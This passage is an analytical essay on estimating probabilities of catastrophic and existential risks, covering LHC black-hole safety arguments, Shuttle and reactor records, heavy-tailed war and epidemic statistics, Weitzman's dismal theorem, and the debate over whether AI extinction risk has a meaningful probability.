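Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) recounts how the argument for the collider's safety changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make black holes. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a safety group answered that such black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation. No experiment has detected this radiation directly, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind it questioned that theory.

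Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) responded with several arguments in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They still expected black holes to evaporate. Even if black holes didn't, cosmic rays should have been making them all along, and the Earth has survived cosmic-ray collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes. Cosmic rays would produce fast black holes, which might fly straight through the planet, while the LHC could produce slow ones. But electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth even if they started fast, so only stable, neutral ones could have gone unnoticed.

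A black hole would lose its charge by a process very similar to Hawking radiation, so if physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge as well. The black holes would then keep their charge, and the Earth's survival would count as evidence of safety. Ellis and colleagues gave another argument to cover black holes that were stable but neutral. If space-time has seven or more dimensions, these black holes would take billions of years to do any harm. If it has five or six, cosmic rays would have created black holes that destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs, but astronomers still see these stars.

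Ord and colleagues praised this structure, in which each layer covers some of the ways the others could fail, but they didn't think it was enough. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X|not A) × P(not A) must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

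Ellis and colleagues gave no probability, writing instead that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes this as part of a deliberate move away from numbers after the trouble over RHIC. CERN's chief scientist told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say that the probability was zero rather than very small.

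It can be reasonable to leave out a probability, because an invented number is worse than none. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos examined whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Kent finds their reasoning convincing, although it contained no probability. The physicist Arthur Compton later reportedly said that the calculated chance had been slightly under three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made up the number. But calling the risk zero doesn't remove the possibility that the argument is wrong, because it only sets P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, to zero.

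### What a judge can do

Opponents of the LHC also went to court. In 2010 a US appeal court rejected a case by Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, partly because the US government didn't control the collider (Zyga, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, 2010). The ruling, reproduced in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), also held that "speculative fear of future harm" gave him no right to sue. Germany's constitutional court dismissed a complaint because the woman who brought it couldn't explain coherently how the disaster would happen, according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). In a later decision, quoted in Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, a German court called a hazard "impossible" in view of CERN's safety reports. The court thereby treated the probability of disaster given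 a sound safety argument as the overall probability of disaster.

Johnson sympathises with the judges, who can't check the physics and would hear from experts who almost all have a personal stake, either a career in the field or a fear of dying. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't help much either. Valuing six billion lives at $5 million each puts the loss at $30 quadrillion. If the chance of disaster is one in a billion, the expected loss is $30 million, which is small next to the billions that the LHC cost, but if the chance is one in a million, it is $30 billion. So the case could depend on how likely the judge thinks an error is.

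Johnson proposes that judges examine the scientists instead of the physics. They could ask how new the theory is, how many assumptions the argument needs, and who wrote it. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN. These questions are sensible and a court could answer them, but they mostly concern P(not A), the probability that the argument is wrong. A judge who learns that the writers had a stake in the result has a reason to trust their argument less, but still doesn't know how dangerous the collider would be if the argument were wrong.

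A court could refuse to accept any risk. In a 1946 case about coal mining under a railway, an American appeal court said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". No argument can reduce the chance of error to zero, so applying that rule to colliders would let anyone stop any experiment too complicated for a judge to follow, as Johnson recognises.

### Shuttles and reactors

We can check estimates of Space Shuttle risk against actual losses, which we can't do for these probabilities of a collider destroying the planet. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost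 300 years and expected to lose only one.

NASA lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights would be about 39% if the risk per flight were 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000. The board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that broke the heat shield, which supports Johnson's idea of examining the people behind an argument.

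This record also shows how quickly experience can expose a bad argument. Suppose that before the first flight you were 99% sure of the managers' figure and 1% sure of the engineers'. *Challenger* broke up on the 25th flight. A first loss on that flight was nearly 800 times as likely at the engineers' rate as at the managers', so your confidence in the managers' figure should have fallen from 99% to about 11%. We can't correct an estimate of existential risk this way, because we would not recover from the first catastrophe.

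The record for nuclear reactors is harder to interpret. In 1975, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used fault trees to estimate the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011, commercial reactors around the world had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the rate the study estimated. Counting smaller accidents at early reactors would make the rate higher.

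But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, and the study covered American designs, not the Soviet design used at Chernobyl. The United States has had one such accident in over 4,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. If the risk were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in 4,000 reactor-years would be 18%, so the American record doesn't refute the study.

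The Shuttle and the reactors are also famous because they had accidents, so they don't show how often safety estimates fail in general. The Shuttle engineers' estimate was good, but the managers made the mistake of believing a tiny probability without evidence for it.

### Abandoning probabilities or widening them

The possibility that an argument is flawed is a much stronger objection to tiny risk estimates than to estimates like 10% for AI. The table compares a one-in-a-billion estimate, whose argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, with a 10% estimate, whose argument has a 30% chance.

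| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total for the one in a billion estimate | Total for the 10% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 7% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 7% |

If the argument behind an estimate of one in a billion is flawed, the estimate can easily be far too low, but it can be too high by at most one in a billion. The 10% estimate could be too high or too low. Even with a 30% chance of a flaw, the overall probability can't fall below 7%, because the 70% chance that the argument is sound contributes that much. Lowering it to 0.1% would require giving the argument no more than a 1% chance of being sound.

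The table also shows how much depends on P(X|not A), roughly the probability you would give X without the argument. Nobody knows how to derive it, though sometimes a rival calculation supplies a value. If you are 99% sure that Fouchier is right and give the other 1% to Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of 0.01 to 0.1% a year, your estimate should be at least one in a million a year, over 30,000 times Fouchier's. The LHC has no rival calculation. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea of the value there, so their demand for a further argument is reasonable. But their formula doesn't show that the risk was ever as high as one in a million.

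They also consider the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. A collider is different because physicists have described how it might cause a disaster. This seems right, but it again relies on judging how likely the catastrophe is when no calculation can be trusted.

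The objection can't be a reason to give up probabilities altogether, because it is itself a calculation with probabilities. Ord and colleagues even apply it to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the total is still

0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6 ≈ 10^−7

or one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Nor are all tiny probabilities suspect. A lottery company can rely on a one in ten million chance of winning, because it knows how the draw works and has the results of many draws to check.

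So the objection supports wider ranges around estimates, and for very small estimates, the range widens almost entirely upward. Researchers can narrow the ranges again by having others repeat the calculations, testing the same model on smaller and more frequent events, and looking for arguments that don't share assumptions. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommends having a separate team play devil's advocate.

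None of this could meet the standard that Kent derives from British rules on nuclear waste. Those rules don't accept a risk of killing about five people if it is above one in a million a year. Scaled to six billion deaths, that limit becomes about 10^−15 a year, and no argument about new physics is reliable enough to establish a figure so low. A physicist could more honestly put the risk from a collider between zero and one in a million. Even the top of that range is over a thousand times lower than the 0.12% the sceptics gave for AI.

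## Rare events that past data cannot measure

When a few enormous events cause most of the harm, even a long and accurate record may include none of them. A risk estimate based on that record can miss the largest danger even if it contains no mistakes. Some statisticians and economists argue that averages, forecasts and cost-benefit analysis stop working in such cases.

### Heavy tails

In a normal distribution, or bell curve, very large values are so rare that they hardly affect the average. Only 0.13% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean (Conte and Kelly, 2021), and fewer than one in 10^23 lie more than ten above it. People's heights roughly follow this pattern, so nobody is three metres tall.

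Death tolls in wars and epidemics have a heavy tail, which many writers call a fat tail. The standard model is the Pareto distribution. If m is the size of the smallest event, the share of events larger than x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

This is a power law, and a is its tail exponent. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail. A tenfold increase in size makes events 1,000 times rarer if a = 3, but only about 13 times rarer if a = 1.1.

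Suppose that a certain type of disaster always kills at least 1,000 people. (The numbers are invented.) If a is above 1, the average death toll is 1,000 × a/(a − 1). The worst 1% of disasters are those that kill more than 1,000 × 100^(1/a) people, and their average is a/(a − 1) times that threshold. So their share of all expected deaths is

0.01 × 100^(1/a) = 0.01^(1 − 1/a)

| Tail exponent a | Average deaths per disaster | Share of deaths from the worst 1% |
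|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 5% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1.2 | 6,000 | 46% |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 66% |
| 1.05 | 21,000 | 80% |

A record of 100 disasters has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none of the worst 1%. If a = 3, the average of such a record will typically be only about 4% too low. If a = 1.1, the missing disasters account for two thirds of the expected deaths, and the average will tend to be near 3,800 instead of 11,000. A record that includes one of them can have an average that is too high, because such a disaster kills 724,000 people on average, which by itself adds over 7,000 to the average of 100 disasters.

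Estimating the exponent first and calculating the average from it doesn't fully solve the problem. With 100 disasters and a true exponent of 1.1, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.11. An estimate one standard error too high is 1.21, which gives an average of 5,800. An estimate one standard error too low is 0.99, and the average is infinite for any exponent of 1 or less. The average of the record then never converges, because larger disasters keep appearing as the record gets longer. The same proportional error around an exponent of 3 only moves the average between about 1,400 and 1,600.

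### Two thousand years of war

The average death toll can't literally be infinite, since no disaster can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to account for this limit. They collected data on 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including mass killings under Stalin and Mao. The largest was the Second World War, with about 73 million deaths.

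They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data. One of its theorems concerns the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold. For a wide class of distributions, the share of these excesses larger than w is approximately

(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When w is large, this is a power law with exponent 1/ξ, so the analyst can study the tail without knowing the rest of the distribution. For the 331 wars with more than 25,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12, which gives a tail exponent of about 0.67. Both this exponent and the 0.63 they found after rescaling each death toll to today's population imply an infinite average.

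To include the ceiling, they stretched the scale before fitting the curve. If H is the world population and L the lowest death toll considered, a toll of y becomes

L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

With a population of 7.2 billion, the Second World War's death toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million on the stretched scale. A toll of 5 billion becomes 8.5 billion, and a war that killed everybody would have an infinite toll. Fitting the power law on this scale and converting the result back gives a finite average. When death tolls are scaled to today's population, the estimated average for wars with more than 145,000 deaths is 37 million, about twice the 18 million average in the record.

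By a rough calculation from the fit to unscaled deaths, about four fifths of this average comes from wars deadlier than the Second World War, which have never happened. The same fit implies that about 1 in 2,800 wars with over 25,000 deaths would kill at least 5 billion people. If ξ is two standard errors higher or lower and the scale stays the same, that share becomes about 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 11,000. These estimates hold only if the curve continues to death tolls almost seventy times larger than any in the data.

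Cirillo and Taleb tested how much errors in the historical record could affect the exponent. Estimates for China's An Lushan rebellion, for instance, range from 8 to 36 million deaths. They repeatedly deleted up to a tenth of the wars above the threshold, and ξ stayed above 1 more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence that a few bad records didn't produce the heavy tail, but it can't show that the curve continues beyond the largest recorded war.

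They also used the data to dispute the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that violence has declined. Wars with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of sixty years without one is e^(−60/93), or about 52%, so the decades without one are weak evidence of a decline. Taleb's technical book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) has a version of the study that focuses on conflicts with more than 50,000 deaths and reaches the same conclusion. But the long gaps between the largest wars also make a decline hard to rule out.

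### Seventy-two epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method to 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The average death toll was 4.9 million, while the median was 76,000. The Black Death accounts for almost 40% of the deaths, and without it the average would be about 3 million.

The 25 epidemics above 200,000 deaths gave a tail exponent of about 0.62. With so few cases, the usual 95% range runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.7, which includes exponents that imply a finite average. Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data might show the average to be finite even without a ceiling, but say it would still be too unstable to rely on. With a ceiling of 7.7 billion deaths, they estimated the average at 7 million.

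The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two colleagues argued that selecting only large epidemics creates selection bias, since tens of millions of small outbreaks must have gone unrecorded. This objection is weak because a study of the tail has to select large events, and adding outbreaks with two deaths each wouldn't change the exponent for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths.

Corral (2020) makes a more serious criticism in *Scientific comment on “Tail risk of contagious diseases”*. He found that the 72 epidemics fit a lognormal distribution well. In this distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and the average is always finite. When he drew 72 random death tolls from this distribution, they showed almost the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average. The power-law exponent also kept rising as he raised the threshold, whereas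 a true power law would have given about the same exponent each time. The power law fitted as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

Corral seems right that the data can't establish an infinite average death toll. But for existential risk, the choice of curve matters less than one might expect. A rough calculation from the two published fits puts the chance that an epidemic in this class kills at least 5 billion people at about 1 in 900 with the power law and 1 in 1,800 with the lognormal. Even when every death toll is capped at the world population, the lognormal gives an average of about 14 million deaths, nearly three times the average in the record.

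Both curves may be wrong at that level, because 5 billion deaths would be 36 times the Black Death's toll. The gap is smaller as a share of the population. On these estimates, the Black Death killed about 35% of the people then alive, and 5 billion deaths would have been 65% of the world's population in 2020.

### Forecasts of a single number

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published single-figure forecasts of total deaths, and critics later complained that the figures were wrong. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, thought that both sides had misunderstood the problem. A forecast of an average is useful only if the averages of real samples come close to it. For a distribution with a tail exponent of about 1.13, they say, it would take 10^14 observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a normal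 distribution. They suggest treating any variable with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice.

A correct forecast of the average will also usually look too high. In one of their examples, a lognormal distribution, 85% of outcomes are below the average and half are below 13% of it. A forecaster could seem less alarmist by giving the median, but the median gives no information about the outcomes that cause most of the deaths.

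Epidemics are especially hard to forecast because they grow exponentially. Suppose infections grow by either 10% or 20% a day, compounded continuously, and the two rates are equally likely. After sixty days, one case would become about 400 or about 163,000, an average of roughly 82,000. A forecaster who used the average rate of 15% would predict about 8,100, a tenth of that average. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected number of cases, even if the estimated rate is as likely to be too high as too low.

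The objection doesn't apply in the same way to a probability of extinction. Extinction either happens or doesn't, and Taleb and colleagues accept that the probability of crossing a threshold can be easier to forecast than an average. They object that such a probability leaves out the size of the loss. For example, two diseases might each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. If they do, the average toll is 1.5 million for a disease with a tail exponent of 3 and 11 million for one with a tail exponent of 1.1. The number of deaths in an extinction is hardly in doubt, but its probability is hard to estimate because past data cover only much smaller events.

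Taleb and colleagues recommend estimating the tail exponent and planning for extremes. They quote the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard", and reply that the problem is even worse, because a distribution based only on past data leaves out extremes that haven't happened yet. The exponent is easier to estimate than the average, but as the invented disasters show, a small error in it can still change the expected loss enormously.

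### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Ignorance can also produce a heavy tail, even if the process itself has a thin one. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He expresses consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, as a multiple C of today's level. In his main example, he assumes that ln C follows a bell curve. An economist who knew the curve's spread could calculate the expected loss, but she has to infer that spread from a limited number of observations.

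If she thinks the standard deviation is 1, an outcome at least four units below the mean has a probability of about 1 in 32,000. If she thinks the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the probability is about 1 in 520. This is because a standard deviation of 1.5 makes the outcome over a hundred times more likely than a standard deviation of 1 does, while 0.5 can at most reduce its probability to zero. Weitzman allows for every possible standard deviation, with no upper limit. Averaging over all of them turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, whose tails follow a power law. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number makes them as thin as those of a bell curve.

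The other ingredient is how much losses matter. In Weitzman's utility function, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. He suggests η = 2. A society that has lost half its consumption then values an extra unit four times as much as we do, and one reduced to 1% of today's level values it 10,000 times as much. If y = ln C and f(y) is its probability density, the expected value of an extra unit is

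∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

As y falls towards minus infinity, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, but f(y) shrinks only as a power of y, so the integral is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up any amount of consumption to guarantee one more unit in the future. Weitzman called it the dismal theorem.

He didn't believe in the infinity and removed it by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum. He derived the minimum from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. If they value civilisation at 100 times a year's consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and if they value it at 1,000 times, about 0.1%. A 1 in 10,000 chance of falling to the minimum adds 1 to the expected value of an extra unit of consumption in the first case and 100 in the second. The answer is finite, but it depends on how much people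 value civilisation, which nobody knows.

The economist William Nordhaus, whose models Weitzman was criticising, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Weitzman's utility function has no minimum, so it implies that we should pay even if the probability of a collision were 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus concludes that losing all consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also points out that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes might not affect which policy is best.

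A heavy tail isn't enough to produce the infinity either. In a simplified version of the problem, the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^k. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite as long as k is greater than η. Nordhaus measured falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, k was 4.2, well above the 2 that Weitzman used for η. For falls of more than 70%, k was 2.4, with a standard error of at least 0.75, so the margin is small for the worst falls. These disasters also happened in single countries, which could still trade with the rest of the world or get help from it.

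Nordhaus used ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C, which would also rule out the infinity. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answers that his point doesn't depend on the particular mathematics. Even with a limit on the temperature, nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. Damage formulas that give similar results for small amounts of warming can give enormously different results for large ones, and the best climate policy depends on which formula is used.

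Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity, because cost-benefit analysis gives an answer once losses have a limit. Depending on that limit, a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. But Weitzman is right that the answer may still depend mostly on outcomes nobody has observed. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018), Quiggin attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that the UN's climate panel classes as "extremely unlikely", meaning a chance of 5% or less. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus himself finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

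### Known, changing and new dangers

Extreme value theory helps most when the process stays the same and only its largest events are missing from the record. Dutch engineers use it to design dykes for seas higher than any yet measured. Natural pandemics fit this condition less well, but researchers can still use the theory to estimate a range of probabilities from the record. Using that range means assuming that no unseen limit or tipping point changes the pattern among the largest events.

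The theory helps less when the process is changing. A war in ancient Italy couldn't spread to Australia or involve nuclear weapons, so two thousand years of wars may be a poor guide to the next one. Taleb and colleagues, like Manheim, think that past pandemics understate the current risk, and they cite a model in which extinction from disease becomes certain once long-distance travel is common enough. In titotal's terrorism example, the exponent varied between 1.5 and 3, enough to change the estimated chance of extinction by a factor of about 30 billion. An analyst can use the old curve as a baseline but needs a separate estimate of how new threats, such as engineered viruses, would change it.

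Extreme value theory estimates the risk of rare disasters from the most extreme past events, so it can't be applied to a technology with no record of disasters. Titotal notes that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Even if there were a trend, it would describe today's systems rather than the more capable ones that people worry about. Extreme value theory therefore can't show whether the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% or the worried experts' estimate of 20% is closer to the truth.

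Taleb, Cirillo and Weitzman all use probability in their arguments. Cirillo and Taleb estimate probability distributions, and Weitzman derives his theorem from Bayes' rule and expected utility. Even the precautionary rule that Taleb and colleagues favour for some dangers depends on a claim about how probable extreme losses are. They criticise people who trust averages, or assume thin tails, without checking whether the data justify it. Their arguments therefore don't support the view that extinction from AI can't be given a meaningful probability.

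## The view that such events have no probability

The idea that some uncertainty can't be measured goes back at least to 1921, when two economists published books arguing for it. Its later supporters include a philosopher of science, a former governor of the Bank of England and the hosts of a podcast. They reject different things, and some reject less than the people who quote them do.

### Knight and Keynes

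Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why businesses make profits. If owners knew the odds of every outcome, they could spread their losses over many ventures and treat them as an ordinary cost, and competition would eliminate profit. So he looked for a kind of uncertainty that nobody can turn into a cost. A gambler can work out the odds of a die from its symmetry, and an insurer can count fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because too few people have faced a decision like his. Knight calls the manufacturer's position uncertainty, and the gambler's and insurer's positions risk.

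He accepted that people form probabilities in such cases. The manufacturer estimates how the expansion will turn out and how far he can trust that estimate, and Knight thought both judgements very important. But Knight denied that there is a group of similar cases from which to calculate or check these probabilities. Even this is a matter of degree, since no two buildings are exactly alike and hardly any decision is wholly unlike all others.

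Knight also held, with some reservations, that when someone faces only a single case, "there is no difference for conduct" between risk and uncertainty. The distinction matters to insurers because they can pool thousands of fires, which makes their total losses predictable, but nobody can pool extinctions. So Knight gives a good reason to doubt a guessed 10% chance of extinction, but he doesn't say that someone who believes the guess should act differently from someone who has measured the same chance.

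In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes treated a probability as the degree to which some evidence supports a conclusion. He argued that many of these degrees have no numerical value, and that we can't always say which of two is greater. For example, when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought that rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely. It is then rational, in his view, to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. On this account, extinction from AI has a probability, but we may not be able to compare it with 1% or even with one half.

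An obvious objection was that Lloyd's of London would quote a price for insuring almost anything. Keynes replied with its prices for the American presidential election of 1912. On 23 August, insurance against a win by Woodrow Wilson cost 60% of the sum insured, compared with 30% for William Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. These add up to 110%, so a broker who sold £100 of each policy would collect £110 and pay out £100, whichever of the three won. He could make this profit even if none of the prices was a sound estimate of a candidate's chances.

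Keynes found a similar problem in a court case over a newspaper beauty contest, where the court needed a probability it didn't have. Fifty finalists were competing for 12 prizes, and one of them sued because the organisers hadn't given her a fair opportunity to attend the final selection. Her chance of a prize had depended on one judge's taste, which nobody could measure. The court still let the jury award her £100. Keynes thought the court had ignored some of the evidence so that it could treat her chance as 12 in 50.

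Keynes returned to the subject in *The General Theory of Employment*, a 1937 article about his economic theory. On questions such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years, he wrote, "We simply do not know." But he added that because we have to act, we behave as if we had calculated the probabilities.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of human history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and no rational method can predict what people will come to know. As Mises Wire explains, he reasoned that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it wouldn't be future knowledge. Popper was arguing against the belief in laws of historical destiny, which he associated with communism and fascism. He accepted that scientists can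 predict what will happen under specified conditions.

The physicist David Deutsch applied the argument to the survival of civilisation in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Ord compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette, but Deutsch contrasts the two because a player's ideas can't change the odds of the game, whereas the future of civilisation depends on ideas nobody has had yet, some of which will create new dangers and others remedies. Deutsch concludes that we don't know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. He also thinks attempts to prophesy are biased towards pessimism, since we can imagine a danger more easily than a remedy that nobody has invented.

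In *Against Longtermism* (2020), the machine learning researcher Vaden Masrani uses Popper's argument to oppose credences about the far future. His main example is a calculation by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill. They suppose that spending $1 billion would reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, and that a quadrillion people are still to be born. A $10,000 donation would then save an expected 100,000 lives, compared with about three if given to a malaria charity. Masrani objects that the malaria figure comes from careful measurement, while the AI figure comes from made-up inputs. He adds that somebody living in the year 1200 couldn't have assigned any credence, even a low one, to the invention of the internet in the 1990s, because they couldn't have conceived of it.

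Popper's argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, but it doesn't rule out credences about their effects. Before I toss a coin, I can't know how it will land, but I can give a 50% chance that in a minute I will know it landed heads. A person in 1200 couldn't have predicted vaccines, but could have had a view on whether plague would still be killing people in a century. People have already thought of an AI takeover, so the argument is a weaker objection to estimates of that risk than to estimates of the *total* risk, which have to allow for dangers and remedies that nobody has imagined.

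Masrani also argues that the probabilities are mathematically undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures. In an endless row of alternating black and white balls, half seem to be black, but someone could rearrange the same balls so that two thirds seem to be. This is a problem only if we try to find the probability by counting futures. If the futures have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, these add up to 1 in any order. Masrani accepts that some infinite sets can have probabilities, but says that we have no probability measure for the set of futures. We could choose one, but we don't know which to choose, and that is a problem with the evidence rather than the mathematics.

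Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that predicting the effects of AI is like predicting climate change, only harder. Masrani replied in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021) that the two differ in kind, because climate forecasts use physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasts extend trends, which can stop at any time. That is a good reason to trust climate forecasts more. But climate forecasts also depend on future emissions, which no physical law determines, so climatologists make separate projections for different emission levels. Forecasters can make conditional predictions about AI too, which Popper's argument allows.

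Masrani and his podcast co-host Ben Chugg defended their position in a debate called *Is P(doom) Meaningful* (2024). Chugg wouldn't give a p(doom), saying that any number would vary wildly from day to day and that he wouldn't bet on it. He accepted probabilities for asteroids because astronomers have counts and physical models. When the debate's host asked Masrani whether the chance of humanity collapsing in the next hundred years was above one in a million, he answered, "Numbers are meaningless." He was still willing to make comparisons, putting AI doom in the same category as the Mayan apocalypse and saying that he felt confident about humanity's next hundred years but wouldn't have on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis.

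### Casinos and jungles

Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, contrasts a roulette table with an unexplored jungle. The gambler knows every outcome and can calculate its probability. The explorer knows there are tigers and snakes but can only guess how likely they are to attack, and the jungle may also contain dangerous species nobody has heard of. Hansson thinks new technologies are more like the jungle, but that risk analysts tend to treat them like the roulette table. He calls this the "tuxedo syndrome" and, in later work, the "tuxedo fallacy".

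Hansson accepts probabilities that come from experience, such as the failure rate of a type of airbag that has been in many crashes, but he wants analysts to keep them clearly separate from experts' guesses. He also denies that anyone can calculate the total risk of a complex technology, because no method can identify every way it might fail.

Worrying about unknown dangers can be a mistake too. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned against producing polywater, supposedly a new form of water, because it might convert all the water on Earth and end all life. Polywater turned out not to exist. If scientists had obeyed the warning, they wouldn't have repeated the experiments, and we might still believe in it. Hansson suggests taking unknown dangers seriously only if acting creates more uncertainty than not acting. He gives them more weight if the technology is new, if its effects could spread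 or last without limit, or if it disturbs a complex system such as an ecosystem. By these criteria, which don't use probabilities, a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one is more worrying than a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King make a related argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). To assign probabilities, you divide 100% among all the possible outcomes. In many real decisions nobody can list them all, so Kay and King think probabilities can't be assigned. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to AI. When a new drug might damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage is and need only find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, some of the worst harms may be ones nobody has imagined.

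One reply is that the list of possible outcomes can be very short. Humanity either goes extinct this century or doesn't, and a life insurer can estimate the chance that a customer will die without listing every possible cause. This reply works less well for other existential catastrophes, because it may be unclear whether some unimagined future would count as one. The insurer also has records of deaths from all causes, whereas for extinction somebody has to guess how much to add for unimagined causes. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen man-made dangers at about 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics. It is hard to see what evidence he could have had for choosing 1 in 30 over 1 in 300.

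Carpenter and colleagues also keep probabilities. They propose that one team imagine catastrophes in detail and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each.

### Catastrophe as fate

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected on moral grounds to weighing the chance of human extinction against the benefits of a technology, though he did not reject the idea that extinction has a probability. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that the effects of modern technology extend far beyond our ability to predict them, and that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity. He therefore proposed a precautionary rule that when predictions conflict, we should give more attention to the bad ones than to the good ones.

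Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher influenced by Jonas, thinks the main obstacle to preventing catastrophes is that people don't believe what they know. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he observes that a catastrophe seems impossible until it happens, and afterwards seems to have been inevitable. Better estimates wouldn't help people who already have the facts and don't act on them. He proposes that we think of the catastrophe as our fixed future, so that it seems real enough for us to prevent it.

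This leads to a paradox, because if we prevent the catastrophe, it was never our future. Dupuy answers that the catastrophe is fated but might still fail to happen, and he doesn't want to call this uncertainty a probability. He compares it to nuclear deterrence, which he thinks works because a war that nobody wants always remains possible.

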